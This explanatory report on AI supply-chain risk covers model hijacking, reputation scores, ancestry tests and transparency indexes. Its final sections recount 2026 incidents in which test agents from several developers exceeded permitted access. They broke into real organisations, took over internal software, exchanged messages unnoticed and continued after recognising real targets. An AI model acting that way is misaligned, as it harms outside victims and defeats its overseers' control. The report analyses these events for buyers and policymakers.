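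The danger is harder to notice after an acquisition. Suppose a company buys a small developer, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so customers' software keeps working and nobody updates it. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same software downloads the stranger's model.

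Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered some of the abandoned names, uploaded their own models and got their code to run inside both services, then removed the harmful part. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names that attackers could take over. Google now checks for abandoned models daily, but Saraf and Balassiano say the underlying problem remains. They report no criminal use of the method.

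In this case, a hash would have been enough. If the hospital's software requests one exact version of a model, it won't find that version among the new owner's files and will stop with an error. The hospital could also keep its own copy of a model it has already checked. Either measure protects the hospital from a change of owner, even if it doesn't know who the new owner is.

### Good behaviour before an attack

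An attacker can also build a good reputation through legitimate work and then misuse it. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, uses the term *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation* for attackers who use accounts with a history of legitimate projects, and build up real downloads and recommendations, so that people will adopt a harmful component. Its term *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a subsequent update that makes a harmless component harmful after people have adopted it. The method works because buyers usually examine a component most carefully before they first use it.

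The best-known precedent is the attack on XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool, summarised in *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025). A contributor opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2021, joined the project that October, did harmless work and eventually became a maintainer. This person added a back door to the software, discovered in March 2024, that could have given attackers full control of affected computers.

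The sampling argument for trusting a long record fails against an attacker who builds a good name for a single attack, because the attacker chooses when to behave well. The reputation condition fails too, because such an attacker never planned to collect the future profits that a good name would bring.

Signatures could not have stopped the XZ attack, because the attacker was a genuine maintainer who could have signed a harmful release. A record of how the release was built might have stopped it, because part of the code that activated the back door was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. Someone comparing the two might have noticed the difference. An SBOM would have helped only after the back door was discovered, by showing organisations whether they had an affected version.

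The hospital can rarely rebuild an AI model to check it against the released version. It can treat each update as a new product and test it, then wait a few weeks before installing it unless the update fixes something urgent. Other customers may find a problem during that time, but only if some of them install the update sooner.

### Scoring the people who contribute

If records of files can't stop a trusted insider, records of people might. Kalu and colleagues propose a score for open-source contributors' security reputation, which project maintainers could consult before accepting their work. They call the idea ARMS, short for Actor Reputation Metric Systems. The score would combine seven signals:

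R = (α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α₇S₇) × C

Each S is a contributor's score between 0 and 1 on one signal, and each α is that signal's weight. The first two signals measure the security flaws in a contributor's code and in the outside components it uses, including how quickly the contributor fixes them. The other five concern the contributor's projects, for instance whether they use code scanning and signatures or let people report flaws privately. C adjusts the total for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are. Contributions to widely used software would count for more.

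Kalu and colleagues have not built or tested the system. They argue that it would have given the XZ attacker a low score, because the account was new, had little public history and concentrated on a few projects. That may be true of October 2021, but by 2024 the attacker had done years of useful work on an important tool, and the score would probably have risen. The researchers concede that no reputation system works against an insider who builds up trust deliberately, though they add that such an attack takes a lot of effort. The system's signals also measure skill and good habits, which a patient attacker may well have.

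The traits that made the XZ attacker look suspicious are common among honest newcomers. Suppose one newcomer in 10,000 is malicious, and a low reputation score flags 90% of malicious newcomers and 20% of honest ones. Only about one in 2,200 of those flagged would be malicious. Kalu and colleagues want maintainers to review contributors with short histories more closely instead of rejecting them, and to treat missing information as unknown. But their worked example counts the XZ attacker's short history as a sign of low reputation, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

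People could also improve their scores without becoming more trustworthy, for example by fixing trivial flaws in one another's projects. The researchers suggest giving recent behaviour more weight and using human moderators, but accept that some gaming would continue. Giving recent behaviour more weight also makes it easier to recover from a bad past, which is fair to contributors who have reformed but also helps attackers.

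A public score could unfairly damage someone's career, so Kalu and colleagues would show it only to projects the person wants to join, and only with the person's consent. They expect some people to contribute less if they know they are being watched, and suggest limiting the system to critical software such as the Linux kernel. An attacker will refuse consent if refusing has no consequences, but penalizing refusal would leave people without a real choice.

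The proposal does not cover stolen accounts. In 2018, attackers used a maintainer's stolen login to publish harmful updates associated with ESLint, a popular tool for checking code. The maintainer's well-deserved reputation made the updates look safer than they were. A signature made with a separately stored key might have helped if users had refused updates without one.

### Composer 2 and tests of ancestry

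A buyer can lack important information even when there has been no attack. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, announced its Composer 2 model without naming the base model. Users soon worked out that it was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed this.

This was a failure of disclosure. A signature on Composer 2 would have correctly shown that the model came from Cursor and that nobody had altered it, but it would not have shown Moonshot's involvement. For that, customers needed a record of the model's lineage. The omission did not make capability tests of Composer 2 less informative, but it meant that customers did not know to check Kimi's licence or look up its known faults.

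When a builder won't name the base model, outsiders can sometimes infer it. Hopkins and colleagues compare a model to a blended soup, whose ingredients are generally hard to identify once mixed. Testing for one suspected ingredient, such as a particular base model, is easier than listing them all.

The test is most reliable when the tester has the weights of both models. Further training usually changes most weights only slightly, so a model's weights tend to stay close to those of the model it came from. Each layer of a model contains many small units, called neurons, whose order is arbitrary. If two builders trained their models separately from random starting points, there is no reason to expect the fifth neuron in one to resemble the fifth neuron in the other.

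A tester can therefore measure how similar two models' neurons are when paired by position, then repeat the measurement 999 times, shuffling one model's neurons each time. If the models are unrelated, the original pairing has at most about one chance in 1,000 of being the most similar. A clear match is strong evidence of a shared origin, though it doesn't show which model came first or whether both came from a third. A builder that wants to hide the connection can rearrange the neurons without changing how the model behaves, and the tester then has to work out which neurons correspond before comparing them.

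Customers without the weights have to compare outputs. A tester might give 400 unusual prompts to the product, the suspected base model and several unrelated models, and count how often the product's next word matches each of the others. Suppose it matches the suspected base model 70% of the time and no unrelated model more than 50%. With 400 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the two models can also be similar because the builder trained its model on the suspected base model's outputs. Extensive later training can also hide a real connection.

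Unlike a test for model substitution, an ancestry test has to allow for differences from the base model, because the builder changed it on purpose. It can also detect only the base models that the tester includes. If the hospital tested the new firm's system against ten public models and found no match, the firm might still have used an eleventh or a private one. Asking the firm to show its licence would be quicker, and the test could then help confirm the answer.

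### Why buyers seldom get these records

Friedman and Leiserson argue that the incentives and market signals needed for such records "remain immature". They blame much of this on the lack of agreement about what a record must contain. Customers don't know what to ask for, and companies that might write software to produce the records don't know what to build. If every customer asks for something different, suppliers have to prepare the same facts many times, which gives them good reason to oppose any requirement.

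They argue that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum because it is voluntary, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose starting with 21 fields about models and datasets, and list the model's origin and lineage separately. Friedman led much of the US government's earlier work on SBOMs, so he may favour the process that produced them, but the complaint about vague elements seems fair.

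The economics of hidden quality explains some of the gaps in supply-chain records. A supplier has to pay to find out what is in its system, and it can't charge more for an accurate record if buyers can't distinguish it from a careless one. A hospital that insists on a record may have to wait longer or choose among fewer suppliers, while the supplier's other customers benefit without having asked for one. The hospital also gains little from the record unless it has staff or software to search it when someone discovers a fault.

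Friedman and Leiserson want governments to work on both supply and demand. Suppliers, customers and researchers would agree on what the records should contain, while contracts would at first require suppliers only to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software that handles card data. Friedman and Leiserson recognise that this early stage is weak, because customers would have to trust suppliers' statements about inventories they never saw. Their model legislation would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum contents, then another 180 days to require the records in government contracts for AI systems.

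The hospital can require in the contract, without waiting for legislation, that the supplier keep a list of its models, datasets and services and use it to tell the hospital promptly whether a newly discovered fault affects the product. If the contract includes the list, a false entry may be a breach even before it causes harm. The new firm, which needs customers, may accept such a clause more readily than the known developer.

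## Measurements of what developers disclose and whether they keep their promises

The hospital's contract binds its supplier but not the company that trained the base model inside the supplier's product, so the hospital depends on what that company chooses or is legally required to publish. Several groups now measure how much the large developers disclose and, less thoroughly, whether they keep their promises.

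### How the Transparency Index works

The most detailed measurement is probably the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a base model). Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and give a point for each yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

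A yes means the developer has published enough information, whatever it reveals. A developer that reports alarming results from a risk test gets the same point as one that reports good results.

In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report answering the questions, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six others that they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. They searched public documents by hand and had an AI agent search separately. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 questions per company and missed information on 8. Two researchers then scored every answer independently and agreed on 89.4% of them.

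Each company received its provisional score and could correct it or supply more evidence. This raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer.

Companies that cooperate therefore have an advantage, especially since they can publish facts for the first time in their reports. The seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in openness, because a company that won't write a report may be secretive in general. But the gap was narrower on six questions that depend only on what is already public, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. On those, the first group averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the second averaged 3.5.

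Developers can also earn a point by admitting that they lack a fact, provided they name whoever has it. This resembles the "known unknown" that Friedman and Leiserson want in supply-chain records, and it helps buyers find out whom to ask. But a high score therefore doesn't show that the developer knows much. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, say they lack important information about how customers use their models, yet they earned most of the points for usage data.

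### Why the average fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that developers' average score on a transparency index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

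The title is true of several companies, but most of the drop in the average has another cause. Only nine companies appear in both years, and their published scores allow a rough calculation:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All companies scored in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that returned, with their 2024 scores | About 55 |
| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49 |
| All 13 companies scored in 2025 | 41 |

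The returning companies' average score fell by only 5 or 6 points. About two-thirds of the 17-point drop in the overall average came from changes in which companies were scored, because some high scorers left and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Even the fall of 5 or 6 points is hard to interpret. It combines large gains at IBM and Writer with an average loss of about 14 points at the other seven. The questions also changed: 55 of the 100 were new, 36 were revised and 9 stayed the same. The researchers made several questions stricter. For instance, a developer could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for part of its 37-point fall.

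The best evidence of a real decline is therefore information that companies used to publish and no longer do. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used for training. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stricter questions can't explain these omissions. Wan and colleagues give examples like these for the nine unchanged questions but no average, which would have been the fairest comparison.

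Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition submitted reports, compared with 30% for 2025. The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early October 2026, and Wan and colleagues' 2026 journal paper covers the same edition.

### What developers leave out

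Developers disclose least about the early layers of the supply chain, where the buyer has the fewest other ways of finding out.

| Topic | Average share of points, 2025 | What a buyer can't learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | How much data there was, and in which languages and subjects |
| Usage | 25% | Whether anyone else uses the model for similar work |
| Computing | 26% | Who ran the training, and on what hardware |
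| How the developer obtained data | 31% | Whether it bought, copied, collected or generated the data |
| Risks | 32% | What the developer looked for before release, and what it found |
| Basic facts about the model | 38% | Size, design and parent models |
| Safeguards for customers to use | 75% | How to protect a product built on the model |

Only 7 of the 13 companies say which other models they used to make their own. The other six leave this out, as Cursor did with Composer 2, so buyers can't check for traits passed on through subliminal learning.

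No company in the index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A model that saw the questions during training can do well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, so even buyers who rely only on published scores need to know about this overlap. The hospital can avoid this problem by testing with its own notes, as long as it has never sent them to the developer.

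Companies are also selective about which results they publish. Twelve of the 13 publish tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Good capability results attract customers, but Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could make lawsuits more likely.

In the disclosure argument from economic theory, silence is a bad sign only when disclosure would do little harm, and several developers say that it would do real harm. Google says it withholds some facts about its training data because they might help attackers poison the data, and figures on computing because competitors could use them to work out its methods. Anthropic answers 27 of the 100 questions with a general statement about proprietary information. These reasons are plausible for some items, but they don't explain,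 for example, why six of the 13 companies disclose no protocol for notifying customers of a new version.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything it is asked about and stay in business. But IBM may have had fewer secrets worth protecting than the largest developers, which makes it a weaker precedent for them. It puts the total cost of its eight-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million, a small sum for a developer of that size.

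A company's customers may also affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 29 for the other nine. Wan and colleagues think business customers have more use for this information, because a firm that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. Four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. But the pattern fits the theory that builders lose little by withholding information nobody asks for.

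A model with public weights isn't necessarily well documented. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of the models that the researchers scored, but their scores averaged about 30. An expert could search those weights for hidden defects but would still know very little about the training data.

### Promises that outsiders can and cannot check

In 2023, AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues examined what 16 signatories had made public about keeping these commitments. The evidence was weakest for the security of weights. Wan and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

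The 11 companies may still have kept their word. A company can protect its weights very well and say nothing about it, and some worry that describing security measures helps thieves. Wan and colleagues later found that 8 of the 13 companies in their index did describe their measures, partly because some made new disclosures for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are an imprecise measure of progress, but they suggest that some companies had said nothing earlier only because nobody had asked persistently enough. Outsiders would still need an auditor to find out whether these eight companies do what they say.

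A promise to publish something by a certain date is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether it has been published. Stanford HAI notes that Google was significantly late in releasing the technical report and model card (a short document describing a model and its tests) for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. A builder's record on promises like this is good evidence of how reliably it does what it says, but only indirect evidence of whether it keeps promises that nobody can check.

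### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to assess companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for action on large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition (July 2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 headings in six areas. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to each company. All but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI replied to the survey.

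Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in their areas of expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The scorecard shows no company above a D+ in that area, though the accompanying text gives the limit as C-.

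Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each heading, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that everyone thought a company mediocre or that half the panel thought it good and half thought it bad. Some headings also have little to do with how carefully a company builds AI. Companies get credit under one for answering the institute's survey, and under another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. A company could reasonably reject that policy and still test its models thoroughly.

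Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. This could easily affect the grades for existential safety, but its effect on the overall results seems modest. Leaving that area out would raise the top four companies' scores by at most about a quarter of a point and wouldn't change their order. The same reviewers graded the other areas, so they may have been harsh in every area, but the unchanged order suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the grades.

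Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, because customers who have a model's weights can add the safety controls that suit them. That is a fair objection to any heading that rewards controls on the developer's own service, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Meta published one when it too was releasing weights. Mistral also hasn't been especially open about how it makes its models. Its closed-weight Medium 3 earned none of the Transparency Index's 34 points for disclosing what went into the model.

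The replies to the previous edition, in December 2025, hardly addressed the grading. According to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable, and OpenAI said it shared its safety frameworks and tested its models rigorously. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

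The reviewers' main complaint about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some companies now make a pause depend partly on what competitors do. Openly rewriting a pledge isn't deceptive, but the company's next pledge deserves less weight because it may change those terms too when they become hard to meet.

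The reviewers also compared companies' policies with their conduct, which a count of published policies would not measure. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, for instance, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

Candour can also lower a company's grade. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said the testing finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time, and the reviewers criticised this. The other companies may have done the same or worse, but they disclosed less for the reviewers to criticise. Graders who want companies to keep answering such questions need to penalise silence at least as heavily as an unflattering answer.

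### Duties to disclose

Developers can ignore an index or a voluntary standard such as the G7's SBOM list for AI, but the European Union's AI Act now makes some disclosure compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies that offer base models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, to publish a summary of their training data using an official template. Penalties for developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

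Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply, or show it some other way. When Wan and colleagues finished their paper, seven of their 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs and Midjourney had not signed, but the duty to publish a summary applies to them too if they offer models in the EU. (One of the researchers who lead the index also helped to write the code.)

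The Act requires developers to publish relatively little. Most of the technical documentation goes to regulators, who can demand it, and to firms that build products on the model. The code encourages developers to consider publishing more but can't require it. The hospital's new supplier may therefore be entitled to documents about its base model that the hospital has no right to see. If so, the hospital should ask the supplier to pass on whatever it is free to share.

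The public summary should fill part of the largest gap in the Transparency Index, and Wan and colleagues expect it to raise scores in the next edition. But the hospital can't use the summary until somebody names the base model. It also wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned documents like those Souly and colleagues used.

In the United States, the rules come from individual states. The Future of Life Institute lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that are in force or soon will be. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Stanford HAI describes California's law as requiring transparency about the risks of the most advanced AI, so the hospital may learn little from it about ordinary errors in patient notes.

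Once the law requires every developer to publish a document, publishing it no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Buyers have to read the document or rely on somebody who has. But a false statement becomes riskier for the developer, because a regulator can investigate and punish it.

### What a score can tell a buyer

Eight companies appear in both indexes, if we treat Google and Google DeepMind as one.

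| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba / Alibaba Cloud | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Both indexes depend heavily on what companies publish, so this doesn't show that transparent companies are safer. A developer that publishes little will do badly on both, however carefully it works. DeepSeek is the clearest exception. It discloses about as much as Meta, largely because it publishes technical details of its models, but it has published no safety framework. IBM, the most transparent company by far, isn't in the AI Safety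 Index.

Both groups of graders also have to accept much of their information without verifying it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. That assumption calls for some caution, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that independent testing doesn't always confirm what developers report.

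There appears to be no published study of whether developers with higher scores later have fewer incidents, though that would be the most useful evidence. Nobody can currently say whether a company with 70 points is safer than one with 30, or by how much.

Such a study would be difficult to do well. With 13 companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Popular products also have more incidents because more people use them, and few developers publish enough usage data to correct for this. Openness can also increase the number of reported incidents. If one developer reports 9 of its 10 incidents and another reports 6 of its 30, the first looks worse even though it is safer and more honest. The AI Safety Index already includes past incidents in its grades, so researchers would have to show that its scores predict new incidents better than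 past incidents do.

Until somebody does this work, the answers to individual questions are more useful to the hospital than the totals. A developer could gain ten points by describing its computing, energy use and organisation chart, which would help some readers but tell the hospital almost nothing about its summaries. Neither index covers a firm as small as the new supplier, so the hospital would have to ask that firm directly. It could use the indexes' questions about parent models, notice of new versions and overlap between training data and tests, and look up the base model's developer in the published reports.

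## Incidents and changes of team at leading developers in 2026

Nobody has shown whether developers with good scores later have fewer incidents, but events in 2026 weren't encouraging. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic found three such cases in its own records in the same month that the AI Safety Index ranked it first of nine companies.

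Most of the cases happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, the developer turns off some of a model's safeguards and tells it to break into a fictional company's computers, to find out what a malicious user could do with it. The tests usually run on a closed network that is not supposed to be connected to the real internet.

| Developer, and what its models reached | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned, and from whom |
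|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which didn't know whose models were responsible; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: a real website, in tests by the contractor Irregular | Not disclosed | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August, from OpenAI |
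| OpenAI: outside online services, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | After 25 July | 3 August, from the institute | 4 August, from OpenAI and the institute |
| Anthropic: three organisations, in tests by Irregular | From April | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta: one organisation, in tests by Irregular | Not disclosed | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August, from The Information, a news site; Meta confirmed it |
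| Google: three companies, in tests by Irregular | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September, from The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it |

Most of these dates come from the developers. OpenAI's technical report covers the Hugging Face break-in, and a post by OpenAI (2026) covers the two outside testers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers Anthropic's three cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its timeline from emails and texts that the Australian government released. Meta and Google have published much less, so their dates come from press reports. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Anthropic later reported a fourth case.

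The incidents caused limited but real harm. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and copied four private code repositories. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen Australian patients' records, but the agent did read non-public statistics and file names.

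The people harmed were outsiders, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident didn't affect its customers' data. One of these developers could therefore harm a hospital that has never bought anything from it. The reputation condition doesn't cover this kind of harm.

### How one disclosure led to others

None of the developers noticed an intrusion while it was happening. Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps other companies manage software flaws, said she was surprised that they weren't monitoring their models in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

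Most of the cases were discovered because someone else had reported a problem first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it announced its break-in. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. After reading OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that, according to Irregular, Anthropic was the first to discover the problem. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and told Meta and Google at about the same time. OpenAI then searched its own past records and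 found the Medicare case.

In the reputation condition, q is the chance that a fault comes to light. Hugging Face's announcement raised q for companies that were not involved in the break-in. A developer that discloses an incident therefore helps its competitors' customers but bears most of the embarrassment itself.

### What a clean record is worth

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed the AI Safety Index, don't appear in the table. A buyer who simply counted incidents would rank them above the four companies that do. They may have had no incidents, but they may also run fewer tests of this kind, or never have searched their records.

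Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. A less thorough search could easily have found none. If another developer had the same record but reviewed only 10,000 of its runs, chosen at random, it would have had about a 36% chance of finding any of the six.

If a buyer thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such incidents, an honest report of "nothing found" from this smaller search should lower that estimate only to about 39%. If the developer hasn't searched at all, the estimate should stay at 50%. The hospital should therefore ask how many records the developer searched and what it was looking for before giving it credit for a clean record.

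Disclosing more can make a developer look worse than one that discloses less. ETV Bharat reports that Gemini stopped when it realised it had reached real companies and that Anthropic's Claude did not, a comparison that was possible only because Anthropic had published the unfavourable details. But Anthropic had described three models separately. One carried on after recognising that its target was real, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Google gave a short account of its model's good behaviour and didn't say which version of Gemini it had tested.

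In its tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 similar events in which models went beyond what it had allowed. OpenAI says that two involved its model and the other 17 involved another developer's. Its announcement doesn't name that developer, so readers can hold the two events against OpenAI but can't tell from the announcement who is responsible for the other 17.

### Speed

OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in one day after linking its models to it, and reported the incident at Irregular within six days. In the Medicare case, its staff had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The public learned of the breach about two weeks later. The speed of disclosure therefore varied as much within one company as between companies, so one prompt announcement is weak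 evidence that the next will be prompt.

The circumstances probably explain some of the difference. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence, so OpenAI couldn't have expected to stay unidentified for long. Prompt disclosure is a stronger signal when the developer might have been able to keep the incident secret. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions, but Anthropic couldn't count on secrecy either once it had told Irregular, which also worked for Anthropic's competitors.

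By the same reasoning, OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the Medicare incident, which Services Australia had not noticed. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the delay unacceptable. He also objects to how OpenAI notified the government, which was by emailing a mailbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The government caused some of the later delay, as staff took about a day and a half to see the email and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days.

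Still, the 29 days before the email are hard to defend. During that time, OpenAI knew about the flaw that had let the agent into the government health portal, but the people running the portal did not. The agency's staff confirmed in mid-September that the flaw was still there.

Google took longest to tell the public. It had known about the Gemini cases for about seven weeks when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google chose not to publicise the cases because they caused no damage, and that it compared them to a bug bounty. But a company that offers a bug bounty invites researchers to look for weaknesses and report them, and nothing suggests that these three companies had invited Gemini. Google also said it had told the three companies and the federal authorities. Telling victims is more urgent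 than telling the public, because it gives them a chance to repair their systems. Still, buyers of Google's products could not take the cases into account until a newspaper found out.

### Completeness

OpenAI was slow over Medicare but unusually thorough about Hugging Face. In its technical report, it admits that in late May one of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI repaired some of the damage and resumed the tests two days later, and agents regained internet access the next day. The managers responsible for such incidents didn't yet understand that the agents had been exchanging messages.

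This account led to headlines such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The criticism is fair, but outsiders would probably not have learned these facts without OpenAI's report. They are useful to a buyer because they show how the builder's organisation handled a warning. Employees had the relevant information in June, but no one decided to stop. The hospital could ask the known developer who has the authority to halt its summarising software if staff find allergies missing from the summaries, and how that person would hear about it.

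OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

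The investigation was independent within limits that OpenAI set. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of them. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

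Anthropic published counts, consequences and an account of each model's reasoning. It argued that its cases were closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values. It also argued that they differed from OpenAI's because its own models had used an open internet connection instead of breaking out. Both points may be right, but Anthropic was judging its own conduct. It said it was discussing an outside review with METR. Meta confirmed its case in a few sentences and promised a full account once it had the facts.

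### A tester that four developers shared

Irregular ran the tests behind Anthropic's first three cases, all of Google's cases, Meta's, and one of OpenAI's. It had mistakenly left its test machines connected to the internet. In at least one test, it had also given the fictional target the same name as a real company, so models looking for the target found the real company. Four developers with separate reputations had the same fault because they used the same supplier.

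Evaluators are part of the AI supply chain because developers give them powerful models with the safeguards off and buyers rely on their results. Lists of what an AI system contains rarely include them, since no part of their work ends up in the product. Irregular had the kind of reputation that attracts evaluation work. Globes reports that the company had helped test several OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that investors valued it at $450 million, though it employs only about 35 people.

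The developers share the blame. Anthropic says that both companies could have checked the connections before testing and watched the records more closely, and that it would approach the repairs as if they were its own responsibility. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, and says Irregular fixed the problem within a day. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

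Irregular was less open about who else was affected. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked on 7 August whether any developers were affected besides the three then known. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and gave no further details. By then Irregular had told Google about the Gemini cases. It may have owed Google confidentiality. Such confidentiality is normal between a contractor and a client, but it means a buyer can't count on an evaluator to reveal what the developer hasn't disclosed.

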